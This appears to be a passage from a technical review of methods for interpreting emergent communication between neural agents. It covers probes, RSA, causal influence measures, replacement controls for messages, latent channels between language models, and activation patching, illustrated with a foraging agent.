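The successful agents' representations aligned with each other but did not stay close to the input. Bouchacourt and Baroni had predicted that training would increase both kinds of similarity. In the first game, photographs of the same kind of object were less alike in the speaker's representation than in the input. The similarity between two avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27, while the similarity between a cabin and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

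Alignment alone is weak evidence of communication. Pairs that failed the second game still had an average score of 0.74. Scores were also above zero before training, because the two agents had similar architectures and random initial weights drawn in the same way. RSA therefore needs an untrained baseline, as a probe does.

RSA can also miss content that a probe would find. Suppose an agent represents each of four pictures (a bright dog, a bright car, a dark dog and a dark car) with two numbers. The first is +10 for bright and −10 for dark, and the second is +1 for a dog and −1 for a car. Brightness dominates the similarities, and the RSA score between these representations and the categories "dog" and "car" is exactly 0. But a linear probe that reads the second number identifies the category every time. The low scores with the input therefore don't prove that the agents had lost all information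 about kinds of object.

The noise test is better evidence of what the agents needed to succeed. When both agents received random vectors instead of photographs, those trained on identical photographs earned 95 percent of the possible reward, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Those trained on different photographs earned 87 percent, slightly more than the 83 percent they earned on new photographs in their own game. The agents could evidently succeed without recognising any objects, even if their hidden states retained some trace of the categories.

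In another test, Bouchacourt and Baroni showed the speaker two noise vectors and switched which one was the target. The speaker's preferred symbol changed for more than 99 percent of pairs, and they conclude that it was comparing the two vectors rather than naming a property of the target. But a speaker with a fixed name for every vector would give almost the same result if it used all 100 symbols equally often, since two random vectors would then have different names 99 percent of the time. With only two symbols, the fixed names would differ about half the time. Bouchacourt and Baroni report the same patterns with vocabularies of 2 to 1,000 symbols, which rules out fixed names if those patterns include the result of this test.

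The shared representations may also lie outside any part that handles messages. In *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) let training change the part of each agent that processes images. They report that the partners' visual representations became more alike, and that the agents represented an attribute more accurately if their messages distinguished it. The same part also had to keep classifying objects during training, so a probe could find the content of messages there, but the part would not be exclusive to communication.

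### When a probe finds nothing

Keresztury and Bruni (2020), in *Compositional Properties of Emergent Languages in Deep Learning*, used a game in which the speaker saw an image with up to five letters and the listener had to choose, from three images, the one with the same spatial arrangement. The agents succeeded about 90 percent of the time, but classifiers trained on the messages could not recover which letters were in the image. RSA scores between speaker and listener were positive but far below 1, compared with 0.98 in the photograph game.

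Keresztury and Bruni conclude that the agents communicated about visual properties simpler than the identity of the letters. The evidence supports this interpretation, since even the visual features captured only part of the information about the letters, and that information declined from one stage of the network to the next.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. The classifier may have had too few examples or been too simple for the code. The listener may also not have needed to know which letters were present. A wrong image differed from the target in at least one spatial relation, and if it contained the same letters, knowing them would not have helped the listener choose.

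### Probes on the messages of moving agents

Patel, Wani and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, studied a task closer to foraging. A navigator searched realistic 3D buildings for coloured cylinders, which it had to find in a given order. It received the colour of its current goal but no map. Its partner, the oracle, received a map showing the goals and the navigator's position, but was not told which goal came next. With messages of two numbers each, the navigator found 63 percent of the goals in sequences of three, compared with 28 percent when the messages were random.

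Linear probes could partly decode these messages. A probe on the navigator's first message identified the goal's colour 69.7 percent of the time, whereas guessing among the eight colours would give 12.5 percent if they were equally common. A probe on the oracle's second message was right 58 percent of the time about which of four ranges of angle, relative to the direction the navigator was facing, contained the goal. Patel and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 25 percent, which assumes the four ranges are equally common. A navigator on its way to a goal will often be facing it, so always guessing "ahead" might score well above 25 percent.

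In a second version, each message consisted of the probabilities of two words, which the researchers sorted into three symbols. This time they predicted the symbol from the situation, not the situation from the symbol. A classifier that knew the goal's colour predicted the navigator's symbol almost perfectly. But the navigator used one symbol for red, white and black goals and another for the remaining five colours. If all eight colours were equally common, even a listener who knew this code could name the colour from the symbol only 25 percent of the time. Predicting messages from referents therefore measures how consistent a code is, but measuring how much a listener can learn from it requires predicting referents from messages.

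A probe may also have to focus on the moments when messages matter. Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments*, trained pairs of agents that could not see each other. In a version of the video game Pong, each pair had to keep two balls in play, and in a game called Collectors they had to reach targets before these disappeared. The researchers combined three methods:

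- *Saliency* is the size of the gradient of an agent's output with respect to each input. The messages became more salient during training as the agents' performance improved.
- *Perturbation* replaced the incoming message with each possible alternative and recorded the largest change in the agent's output. The changes came in bursts, with little effect between them.
- *Diagnostic classifiers* tested guesses about what the messages meant, using only the steps at which perturbation had a clear effect.

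A further test confirmed that the agents used the channel sparsely. With one-symbol messages, a game of Pong lasted 844 steps on average. Replacing messages with noise at the steps where perturbation had little effect reduced this to 803, while noise at the other, more sensitive steps reduced it to 444. In Collectors, noise at the sensitive steps shortened games from 231 to 47 steps according to the paper's table, but from 272.7 to 38.2 according to its text.

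In Pong, a classifier given both agents' messages correctly identified which agent was higher on the screen 68 to 72 percent of the time, depending on message length. A classifier given everything one agent received, including its partner's message, reached 88 to 93 percent. Wolff and colleagues acknowledge that some of this accuracy may come from the agent's view, because when an agent is close to one ball, its partner is probably near the other. They think this is unlikely to explain the result because messages matter most when the view is ambiguous. A classifier trained on the view alone would have tested this directly.

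These probes take the messages as input, so they can show what information passes between agents but not where either network stores it. This limitation matters less in Pong and Collectors, where the agents have no memory. The forager does have memory. For such agents, Wolff and colleagues suggest applying the classifiers to hidden states, which may contain information from earlier messages.

### Interpreting messages without labels

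Researchers can also work out what a message means from how agents use it. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, translated the messages of trained agents into English by matching the beliefs that a rational listener would form. If the speaker observes $x_a$ and sends message $z$, a listener that observes $x_b$ should believe

$$\beta(z,x_b)=p(x_a\mid z,x_b)=\frac{p(z\mid x_a)\,p(x_a,x_b)}{\sum_{x_a'}p(z\mid x_a')\,p(x_a',x_b)}$$

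Suppose a forager's partner sends message 2 with probability 0.9 when food is to the north and 0.1 when it is in any of the other three directions. If all four directions are equally likely beforehand, a forager that receives message 2 should believe the food is to the north with probability 0.225/0.3 = 0.75. If the forager can also see that there is no food to the east or west, that probability rises to 0.9. The same message therefore supports different beliefs depending on what the forager sees.

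Andreas and colleagues translate a message by finding the English phrase that would give the listener the most similar beliefs, averaged over the situations in which speakers use them. They measure the difference between beliefs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the beliefs are identical. The method requires no labels for the messages, but it requires models of how agents and people choose what to send. They prove that if the average divergence is at most $D$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a rational listener that receives translations loses at most $\sqrt{2D}$ in expected reward.

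They tested the method on a game in which two cars had to cross a junction without seeing each other. The listener had to work out from a message which of two situations the speaker was in. Trained agents got this right 85 percent of the time with each other's messages. A simulated human listener got 57 percent from the method's English translations of the agents' messages, 50 percent from random translations, and 45 percent from translations chosen by how often phrases and messages occurred in the same situations. Agents got 61 percent from translated human messages. Much of the content was therefore lost in translation.

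Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, consider an observer who sees the messages and the listener's moves but not what either agent saw. The observer assumes the listener takes the shortest route. If the listener moves right, right and up on a four-by-four grid, it must have started in one of the two left columns, and its goal must be in one of the two right columns and the top three rows, which leaves 6 of the 16 squares as possible goals. Other episodes with the same message narrow the possibilities further.

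They also trained a network to make these inferences on a five-by-five grid. It identified 12 of the 25 goals exactly, missed 12 by one step and missed the last by two. The researchers assigned the messages to goals themselves and used the same policy to generate the moves and to interpret them, so they did not test the method on a code that agents developed. The method also assumes that the listener follows the messages. In their game, the listener had to follow them because it could not see the goal. But a forager might walk north because it sees food there, and the method would then give its partner's message a meaning that the forager never used.

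Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, look for rules in the messages themselves. Their algorithm groups the messages by an attribute of the image, such as its first shape, and finds the positions that hold the same symbol in every message of a group. It discards positions that never vary in any group and links the remaining patterns to attributes.

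Vanderplaetse and colleagues applied the algorithm to speakers that described images of two shapes and their relative position. In one condition, seven of the ten symbols were the same in every message. The other three indicated the shape when both were the same, or whether both were filled or both empty. The algorithm found no pattern for relative position, and they conclude that the messages did not convey it. But the algorithm requires a symbol to be the same in every message in a group, so it could miss one that indicates position in most messages but not all. A probe could detect such a tendency.

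The algorithm was also less useful for the more successful agents. Listeners chose correctly about 95 percent of the time on photographs of people, animals and round objects, compared with 24 to 36 percent on the images of shapes. But the similarity of two photographs' messages was almost unrelated to the similarity of their attributes, and at least one speaker seemed to use whole messages as names for single attributes.

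### Content that the agent does not use

A probe can decode content that plays no part in what the agent does. In the system studied by Patel and colleagues, a navigator and an oracle exchange messages twice at each step. The navigator's second message updates the oracle's internal state one last time, and the oracle then, by design, discards this state without using it. A probe might well find the goal's colour in that state, but the information could not affect what either agent does.

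Agents can also use message content in some situations and ignore it in others. When the navigator could see the goal, the oracle kept sending the same kinds of message, but replacing them with random ones did not affect the navigator's performance. When the researchers placed a false goal in the building without changing the oracle's map, the share of goals found dropped to 29 percent. They conclude that the navigator relies on its own vision once it can see a goal. A probe trained on every step would find the location in the messages whether or not the navigator used them.

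Hidden states can also contain content that the network doesn't use. Saha and colleagues trained networks to judge motion and colour, and found that removing any one of the directions that best predicted the evidence hardly affected accuracy.

### Erasing what the probe has found

An experimenter can test whether an agent uses decodable content by removing that content from the hidden state and letting the agent continue. Zhang, Phi and colleagues removed the shared directions from the chaser's hidden state in this way, but to remove decodable content, the experimenter has to find the directions that hold it.

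Erasing the direction that a probe reads may not remove the content. Suppose that one hidden unit holds $m+n$ and another holds $n$, where the message $m$ and an unrelated variable $n$ are each independently +1 or −1. The best linear probe subtracts the second unit from the first, which gives $m$ exactly. Erasing this direction sets both units to their average, $m/2+n$, from which a new linear probe can still recover the message 75 percent of the time.

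A better choice is the direction between the average hidden states for the two messages. These averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so erasing that direction sets the first unit to zero, which removes the message completely and leaves $n$ intact in the second unit. With four possible messages, the differences between the averages span up to three directions, and the experimenter erases all of them. Once the averages are equal, a linear probe can't achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the hidden state. A nonlinear probe might still find the content, so it is worth retraining both kinds after the erasure.

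If the forager then fails to follow messages but still follows a brief visual cue, it was using the erased content, and that content was specific to messages. If it fails at both, the erased hidden-state directions may have represented spatial direction in general or a plan to move. Erasing random hidden-state directions with the same variance shows how much damage to expect from the disturbance alone.

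If the erasure has no effect, the agent may not need the content, or it may have another copy. The forager receives a message at every step, so the next message can also restore the erased content. To prevent this, the partner can send one informative message followed by random ones. The experimenter would then erase the content at every step from its arrival until the forager acts.

The speaker's weights partly show which decodable content affects its messages. The forager computes its message from the scores $V_m h$ and its move from $V_a h$. Adding a direction $d$ to the hidden state changes the message scores by $V_m d$. If this raises or lowers every score by the same amount, the message probabilities stay the same and $d$ has no direct effect on the current message, even if a probe can decode it. It may still affect later messages through the recurrent weights $U$. The experimenter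 can also erase $d$ from only the copy of the hidden state that is multiplied by $V_m$. The agent could still use the content to choose its move, so any change in its messages at that step would come from removing the content from the message computation.

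## Testing whether a message changes what the listener does

Before searching a listener's network for the part that interprets messages, an experimenter should check whether messages affect what the listener does. If the forager would move in the same way whatever its partner sent, there is no interpretation to locate, even if a probe can decode every message from its hidden state. This check is simpler than searching the network because it only requires changing the incoming message and recording the agent's behaviour.

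### Signalling without listening

An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows *positive listening* if some message changes its behaviour. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* defines both terms and treats them as a matter of degree, because almost any agent with a communication channel will show both slightly.

In that paper's matrix games, two agents see a table of payoffs, exchange messages and then each choose an action. The researchers measured signalling with *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, which is zero if neither helps to predict the other. The scores below are for the agents described earlier, whose messages were correlated with their own actions but hardly affected their partners. Each of these agents had two actions and saw new random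 payoffs every round.

| Training | Speaker consistency |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.202 |
| A random symbol replaces each message before it arrives | 0.198 |
| No training of the weights that produce messages | 0.171 |
| Separate networks for actions and messages | 0.028 |

The score stayed the same even though the random symbols made it impossible for messages to help either agent. The researchers explain the correlation as a by-product of using the same network for actions and messages. The last hidden layer separates situations by the action the agent is about to take, so even random weights from this layer to the message will tend to produce different messages for different actions. The forager's messages could predict its moves for the same reason.

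The messages also added little to what the agents could already see. A probe predicted the partner's action about as well from the payoffs alone as from the payoffs and the message together.

The weights that carry incoming messages can rule out listening but can't confirm it. If every entry of $W_m$ were zero, no message could affect the forager. In the matrix games, the corresponding weights were about as large as those for the payoffs, even though the agents mostly ignored the messages.

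### Causal influence of communication

The paper's own measure of listening is the *causal influence of communication*, or CIC. It works as follows:

1. Generate a situation and give each agent its observation.
2. Compute the probability $p(m)$ that the speaker sends each possible message.
3. Give the listener each message in turn, with the same observation, and record the probability $p(a\mid m)$ of each action.
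4. Average over the messages to get $p(a)=\sum_m p(m)\,p(a\mid m)$.
5. Compute the mutual information between message and action in this situation, and average it over many situations:

$$\mathrm{CIC}=\frac1T\sum_{\text{situations}}\;\sum_{m}\sum_{a}p(m)\,p(a\mid m)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid m)}{p(a)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of situations. Suppose the partner sends "left" or "right" with equal probability, and the forager goes the way the message indicates 90 percent of the time. Overall it goes each way half the time, so the CIC is $0.9\log_2(0.9/0.5)+0.1\log_2(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.53 bits. A forager that always followed the message would score 1 bit, and one that ignored it would score 0.

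In the matrix games with two actions, the paper reports an average influence of 1.408 and a minimum of 1.386 rather than 0. That minimum is the natural logarithm of 4, the number of possible messages, so the published values seem to include a constant that is not in the formula. Without it, the average influence was only about 0.03 bits.

The calculation has to hold the situation fixed. Suppose one message means "come here" and another means "keep away", and the partner is equally often to the forager's left and right. Over many episodes, each message precedes as many left moves as right moves, so messages and moves appear unrelated even though the message determines the move within any one situation. An older measure, *instantaneous coordination*, pools all the situations and would miss this relationship.

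For a recurrent agent, the situation includes the hidden state. The experimenter can save the forager's hidden state just before a message arrives and run the next step from it four times, once with each message. One step may not be enough, because the forager might store the message and act on it only when it reaches a fork. The one-step CIC would then be zero even if the message decided the route. Continuing each run for several steps would reveal the message's effect. When there are too many possible messages to try, the paper suggests sampling a few from the speaker.

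### Message Effect in two-way exchanges

CIC weights each message by how often the speaker sends it. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, object that this weighting can hide a strong response. If a speaker says $u$ 99 percent of the time and $v$ otherwise, and the listener always repeats what it hears, the listener's reply depends entirely on the message, but the mutual information is only 0.08 bits.

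Their *Message Effect* compares the listener's response to the real message with its average response to replacements:

$$\mathrm{ME}^{A\to B}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid m)\,\big\|\,\tilde p(z)\big),\qquad \tilde p(z)=\sum_{m'}\tilde p(m')\,p(z\mid m')$$

Here $m$ is agent A's message, $z$ is the pair of agent B's next choice and next message, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The distribution $\tilde p(m')$ gives every symbol the same probability, however rarely A uses it. In the example, the Message Effect of $u$ is 1 bit.

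For locating interpretation, whether the listener *would* respond to a message matters more than how often it receives that message. But if every message has equal probability, an arbitrary reaction to a symbol the speaker never sends would count as an effect, even though training has not shaped the listener's response to that symbol.

Bouchacourt and Baroni tested the measure on the game in which one agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools. The agents take turns sending one of ten symbols until one of them picks a tool. A game counts as *bilateral communication* if each agent sends at least one message with an effect above 0.1.

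| Agents | Best tool chosen | Bilateral games | Effect of fruit player on tool player | Reverse effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, messages blocked | 84.8% | 1.4% | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| No memory, messages allowed | 96.9% | 88% | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Memory, messages blocked | 88.5% | 3.8% | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Memory, messages allowed | 97.4% | 78% | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The improvement in performance therefore came with influence in both directions. The sizes of the effects are harder to interpret. With ten equally likely symbols, the exact formula gives at most the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, because the real message makes up a tenth of the average. Values above this limit probably arise because the researchers sampled ten replacements at random, which often leaves out the real message. The threshold of 0.1 is also low, since the agents with blocked messages exceeded it on average in one direction.

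Agents with memory but no messages still did better than agents without memory, partly because they used the choice to continue or stop as a signal. Lazaridou and Baroni cite this as a way for agents to exchange information regardless of what their messages contain. The Message Effect keeps that choice fixed, so it does not count such signals. Similarly, a forager could learn where food is by seeing where its partner goes, and changing the message would not affect this.

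When an agent played against a copy of itself, it chose the best tool only 67 percent of the time, less often than agents that had never exchanged messages. This suggests that each agent described fruit in one code and understood its partner's descriptions in another. The researchers obtained this evidence without looking inside the networks.

### What to send instead of the real message

The replacement determines what a test measures, and each option has its own confound.

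| Replacement | What the comparison tests | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or all zeros | Whether the presence of a message matters | An empty channel may be unfamiliar and disrupt the listener |
| One constant symbol | Whether changes in the message matter | The constant is sometimes the real message |
| Another possible symbol | Whether the listener responds to the choice of symbol | The speaker may never send it in that situation |
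| A message from another episode | Whether the message has to fit the situation | It may mislead the listener, or mean the same as the real one |

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* warns that setting messages to zero at test time can make a network fail even if the messages contained nothing useful. To compare rewards with and without communication, it recommends training separate agents without the channel. This comparison is also confounded. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that a channel adds capacity to the network, which may help agents learn even if they never communicate through it.

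Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, compared several replacements in a task that the receiver couldn't do alone. Both agents were copies of one language model. The sender passed on its *key-value cache* instead of text. This cache stores the numbers that a transformer's attention heads use to retrieve information from earlier input. The sender read a list of four invented names and their code words, and the receiver had to say which name had a given code word. Qwen3-8B answered 500 questions in each of three runs.

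| Cache the receiver got | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The real one | 100% |
| One from a similar list without the answer | 24.3% |
| One from another question | 11.1% |
| All zeros | 1.8% |

No replacement contained the answer, and guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. With the irrelevant list, the receiver did about as well as guessing. A cache from another question misled it into giving the answer that fitted that question about 64 percent of the time. Zeros contain no false information but lowered accuracy even more, probably because the receiver often failed to give a usable answer, which counted as wrong. The irrelevant list is the cleanest replacement because it removes the answer and little else. For the forager, the equivalent would be a message its partner sends when the partner sees no food.

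### A small drop in a grid world

Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, trained two agents to occupy two goals on a six-by-six grid. Both agents saw the whole grid, and each sent one bit per step. When the researchers set every message to 0 in testing, success fell from 89.4 to 88.6 percent and the average episode lengthened from 4.39 to 4.43 steps. In a version where the agents saw only nearby cells, success fell from 31.89 to 30.26 percent. Hill and colleagues conclude that the agents actively use the messages to coordinate, and that messages help more when agents see less.

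The evidence for this is weak, because the tables give no confidence intervals and such small differences could be due to chance. If all the episodes were independent, a difference of 0.8 points would require nearly 12,000 episodes per condition to be significant at the 5 percent level. The difference of 1.63 points would require about 6,200.

Replacing messages with 0 may also hide their effect. Since 0 is one of the two real messages, it is unlikely to disrupt the agents by being unfamiliar, but the replacement changes nothing on steps when the partner would have sent 0 anyway. If those are most of the steps, the agents could rely on the messages and still perform almost as well without them.

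Hill and colleagues also report that one agent moved up 13.5 percent of the time after receiving 0 and 4.5 percent after receiving 1. But both agents could see the same grid, so its layout could have determined both the message and the move. Giving the agent each bit in the same state and comparing its move probabilities would show whether the message changes its move. This test would also detect messages that affect which goal each agent takes without changing how often the agents succeed.

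### Latent messages between language models

Other researchers have tested whether channels between language models transmit what their designers claim. The comparisons they used apply to any listener, but the results are not evidence about emergent communication, because engineers designed the channels and the models could already use language.

Zhang and Emu (2027), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested a channel that passes on internal states. The paper carries a 2027 date but appeared in July 2026. The receiver answered each question in four settings:

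- with no message;
- with an *other-example message*, which the sender produced from a different question and which was of similar length;
- with a *self-generated message*, which the receiver produced itself using the same amount of computation;
- with the *current-example message*, the real one.

Zhang and Emu define five measures:

| Measure | What it compares | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The real message and a fact about the sender | Whether the message reveals if the sender's own answer is correct |
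| Positive listening | Real message and none | Whether the receiver's predictions change |
| Causal influence of communication | Real and other-example messages | Whether the receiver's predictions change |
| Content-attributable gain | Real and other-example messages | Whether accuracy improves |
| Self-substitution gap | Real and self-generated messages | Whether accuracy improves |

Causal influence here is a distance between two sets of predictions, not the mutual information over all messages that the matrix-game study used.

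A message's overall effect on accuracy is the effect of an other-example message plus the content-attributable gain. The table gives this breakdown in percentage points for GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics problems).

| Model and benchmark | Overall effect | Other-example message | Content-attributable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
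| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K was about the same with the real message as with no message, but the breakdown suggests that two effects nearly cancel out. A message about the wrong problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and the right content recovered most of that loss. Comparing only the real message with no message would miss both effects. The 6.17-point drop can't be attributed purely to the presence of a message, because a message about another problem may also mislead the receiver.

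For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, both parts have the opposite sign, but their confidence intervals include zero, so the reversal may be noise. The samples were small, with 100 GSM8K problems for the smaller model and 60 for the larger.

A message's useful content may not need to come from a second agent. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B did 2.00 points worse with the real message than with one it generated itself, though the interval includes zero. On MATH-500, however, Qwen3-8B did 10 points better with the real message than with its own, with an interval of 2.5 to 20 points based on 40 problems.

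Cheng and colleagues tested a similar relay with 500 questions in each of five runs. On GSM8K, accuracy with the real cache was within 2.8 points of accuracy with a cache from another question for three sizes of Qwen3, including the 4B model. Zhang and Emu's gain of 5.17 points is outside that range. The set-ups were not identical, but Cheng and colleagues had far more data, so the true gain is probably smaller than 5.17 points.

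On MedQA, a set of medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 points, while replacing it with a cache from another question lowered the score by only 0.4. An experimenter who used zeros as the only control would have attributed the improvement to the message's content, even though almost any cache could provide it.

The receivers may still have been able to interpret the caches. Qwen3-8B read them perfectly in the code-word task, but on the benchmarks it could work out answers from the question alone. The forager, too, may ignore a message about food it can already see. An experimenter who finds no effect in that situation should repeat the test with food that only the partner can see.

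### Checking that the answer follows the message

A fall in accuracy shows that replacing a message did harm, but a stronger test is to predict what the listener will do instead. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. The researchers let two models exchange four vectors of 128 numbers while they worked, and used supervised training to control what the channel carried.

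In one task, the sender and receiver each got part of a chain of facts. The test examples came in pairs that gave the receiver the same text but changed one of the sender's facts, and with it the correct answer. The small model Tiny-A2D was right 72.9 percent of the time with the real message, 8.6 percent with no message and 9.3 percent with a message from another example. When the researchers swapped the sender's fact, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4 percent of examples, but its new answer fitted the new fact in only 72.9 percent. Counting changed answers alone would therefore have included the 16.5 percent of examples in which the answer changed but did not follow the fact.

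The larger model, Dream-7B, did a task in which one agent knew which of ten codes to find and the other had the table of codes. After the researchers swapped an entry in the table, the first agent gave the new code every time.

On science questions that required two facts, one held by each agent, Dream-7B scored 72.6 percent without messages, 80.8 percent with real messages and 46.8 percent with messages from other questions. Gazzaev and colleagues call the 34-point difference between real and mismatched messages a content effect. Real messages raised the score by only 8.2 points over no messages, and mismatched messages lowered it by the other 25.8. Both changes show that the receiver uses the content.

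The timing of exchanges also mattered. On the science questions, a single exchange just before the answer gave 87.8 percent, better than four exchanges along the way. In the code task, a single late exchange gave only 10.8 percent, because the agent with the table had to learn which code to look up before it could reply. A test that changes a message at only one step could therefore miss an effect at another step.

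To apply this test to the forager, the experimenter could replace a message that means "north" with one from an episode in which the food was to the east, and repeat this at different steps. If the forager then goes east more often than it does after an uninformative message, it is following the content. If it only stops going north, the replacement may simply have disrupted it. The experimenter would then trace the message's effect through the forager's internal components at the steps where the swap redirected it.

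## Tracing a message through an agent by causal mediation

A message changes the forager's next move by changing activations inside the network. *Causal mediation analysis* measures how much of the message's effect passes through one component, called a *mediator*. It changes only what differs between one message and another, whereas a lesion removes everything the component carries.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

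Suppose a listener has to choose between objects A and B, and the message it receives names one of them. Let $Y(m,c_n)$ be the probability that it chooses A when it receives message $m$ while component $c$ has the activation it would have had under message $n$. In an ordinary run, $m$ and $n$ are the same. The effects are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{total}&=Y(A,c_A)-Y(B,c_B)\\ \text{indirect}&=Y(B,c_A)-Y(B,c_B)\\ \text{direct}&=Y(A,c_B)-Y(B,c_B)\end{aligned}$$

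The total effect is how much swapping the messages changes the choice. The indirect effect is the change when only the component behaves as if message A had arrived. The direct effect is the change when everything except the component behaves that way. It is called direct because it bypasses this component, though it may still pass through many others.

*Activation patching* measures the indirect effect by copying an activation from one run into another:

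1. Run the listener on message A and store the component's activation.
2. Run it on the counterfactual message B, with the same observation and the same earlier hidden state.
3. Run it on B again, overwrite the component's activation with the stored value from A, and let the network continue.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3, average over many situations, and divide by the average total effect.

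If the listener chooses object A with probability 0.9 on message A, 0.1 on message B and 0.5 after the patch, the total effect is 0.8 and the indirect effect through the patched component is 0.4, or half the total.

A fourth run, on message A with the component's activation from B, may give a different share. If the effects of the two routes simply added up, the probability would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. Suppose it falls only to 0.7. The component then accounts for 0.2 of the 0.8, or a quarter. The direct effect is 0.6, so the direct and indirect effects add up to 1.0, more than the total effect of 0.8. The rest of the network can partly make up for the component when it has received message A, so the component accounts for half the effect only when its activation from A is patched into a run on B.

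### One method under several names

Judea Pearl defined natural direct and indirect effects in 2001. Jesse Vig and colleagues applied them to language models in 2020, in a study of gender bias that compared sentences differing in a single pronoun. Atticus Geiger and colleagues used *interchange interventions* in 2021. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues named their version *causal tracing*. They ran a model on a clean input and a corrupted one, then restored activations from the clean run into the corrupted run. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these as activation patching.

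*PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one activation from the first run into the second moves the answer towards "Paris", that activation is enough to produce the change in that context.

An interchange intervention also tests a hypothesis about what an activation represents, because the hypothesis predicts the result of the swap. In *What You Can't See Is What You Learn*, Marincat (2026) trained groups of four modules to apply a series of operations to a number from 0 to 16, with arithmetic that wraps around at 17. The modules shared one small language model and passed on their results as pairs of vectors. Suppose the running value is 5 and the next operation adds 3. If the vectors represent the running value, swapping in vectors from another episode with the value 5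 should leave the answer at 8, while swapping in vectors for 9 should change it to 12.

In six groups that Marincat selected after training, swapping in a vector with the same value preserved behaviour 94 to 100 percent of the time, and swapping in one with a different value steered the answer towards the predicted one. An extra classifier read the vectors during the first half of training, which may have encouraged this code. These swaps took place at the channel, so they are evidence about what the messages mean but not about which component interprets them.

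### Patching a speaker

To patch a speaker, the experimenter changes what it sees and measures the change in its message. In the same runs, the experimenter also records the speaker's probability of each move, which helps separate speaking from acting. The numbers below are invented for a forager that sees food to the north or to the east.

| Run | Sends the message for "north" | Moves north |
|---|---|---|
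| Food to the north | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Food to the east | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Food to the east, unit 1 patched | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Food to the east, unit 2 patched | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Unit 1 carries 80 percent of the effect on the message and 80 percent of the effect on the move, so it probably represents where the food is. Unit 2 carries half the effect on the message and none of the effect on the move, so it is a candidate for a speaking component. If the speaker has two symbols for the same direction, a patch could change the symbol without changing its meaning. Passing the patched speaker's message to an intact listener would reveal this.

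*Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (2024) divides a communicating agent into four modules: perception, message generation, message understanding and action. If the designer built these modules separately, an experimenter can patch the representations that pass between them. The agents in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) instead use all their learned parameters for both speaking and listening. An experimenter could record a unit's activation while such an agent speaks about a red object, then copy it into a run in which the agent listens. If the agent then picks the red object, speaking and listening use the same code in that unit. Copying activations between two foragers would be much harder to interpret, because they start from different random weights.

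### Patching at different time steps

In a recurrent agent, the experimenter has to choose a time step as well as a component. Suppose a message arrives at step 1 and the forager reaches a fork at step 5. A storage unit keeps the message through its own recurrent connection. At every step, a readout unit takes the storage unit's value from the previous step and determines the move. The table gives the share of the message's effect on the move at step 5.

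| Unit patched | At one of steps 1 to 4 | At step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 100% | 0% |
| Readout | 0% | 100% |

Patching only at the fork would miss the storage unit, and patching only on arrival would miss the readout unit. Language models show a similar shift across layers. When a model in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) had to repeat the subject of an earlier sentence, patching worked best at the subject's position in early layers and at the end of the text in late layers.

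Two easy checks can reveal errors in the procedure. First, patching activations from before the message arrives must have no effect, because they are identical in both runs. Second, copying the whole hidden state after the message arrives must reproduce the message's entire effect, provided that all later inputs are the same, because the message can then influence the forager only through that state. If either check fails, the procedure contains an error.

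If the agent is free to move, the experimenter can keep later inputs the same by replaying recorded views, positions and messages until the step of interest. The experimenter can then compare only the probabilities of the move at that step.

Researchers can block a message in a transformer by cutting the attention from later positions to the message's words. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) points out that recurrent layers have no such connection to cut. In the forager, the experimenter has to patch the hidden state instead.

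### Telling a message component from a decision component

A large indirect effect doesn't show that a component is specialized for messages. A unit that drives movement to the left will mediate the effect of any message that makes the forager turn left. To rule this out, the experimenter can hold the message constant, change the agent's own observation, and patch the same unit at the same step. The brief visual cue from the lesion tests would be suitable because it requires the same memory and moves as the message.

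| What the component does | Share of the message's effect | Share of the cue's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Interprets messages | Large | Near zero |
| Interprets the visual cue | Near zero | Large |
| Represents direction in general, or plans the move | Large | Large |

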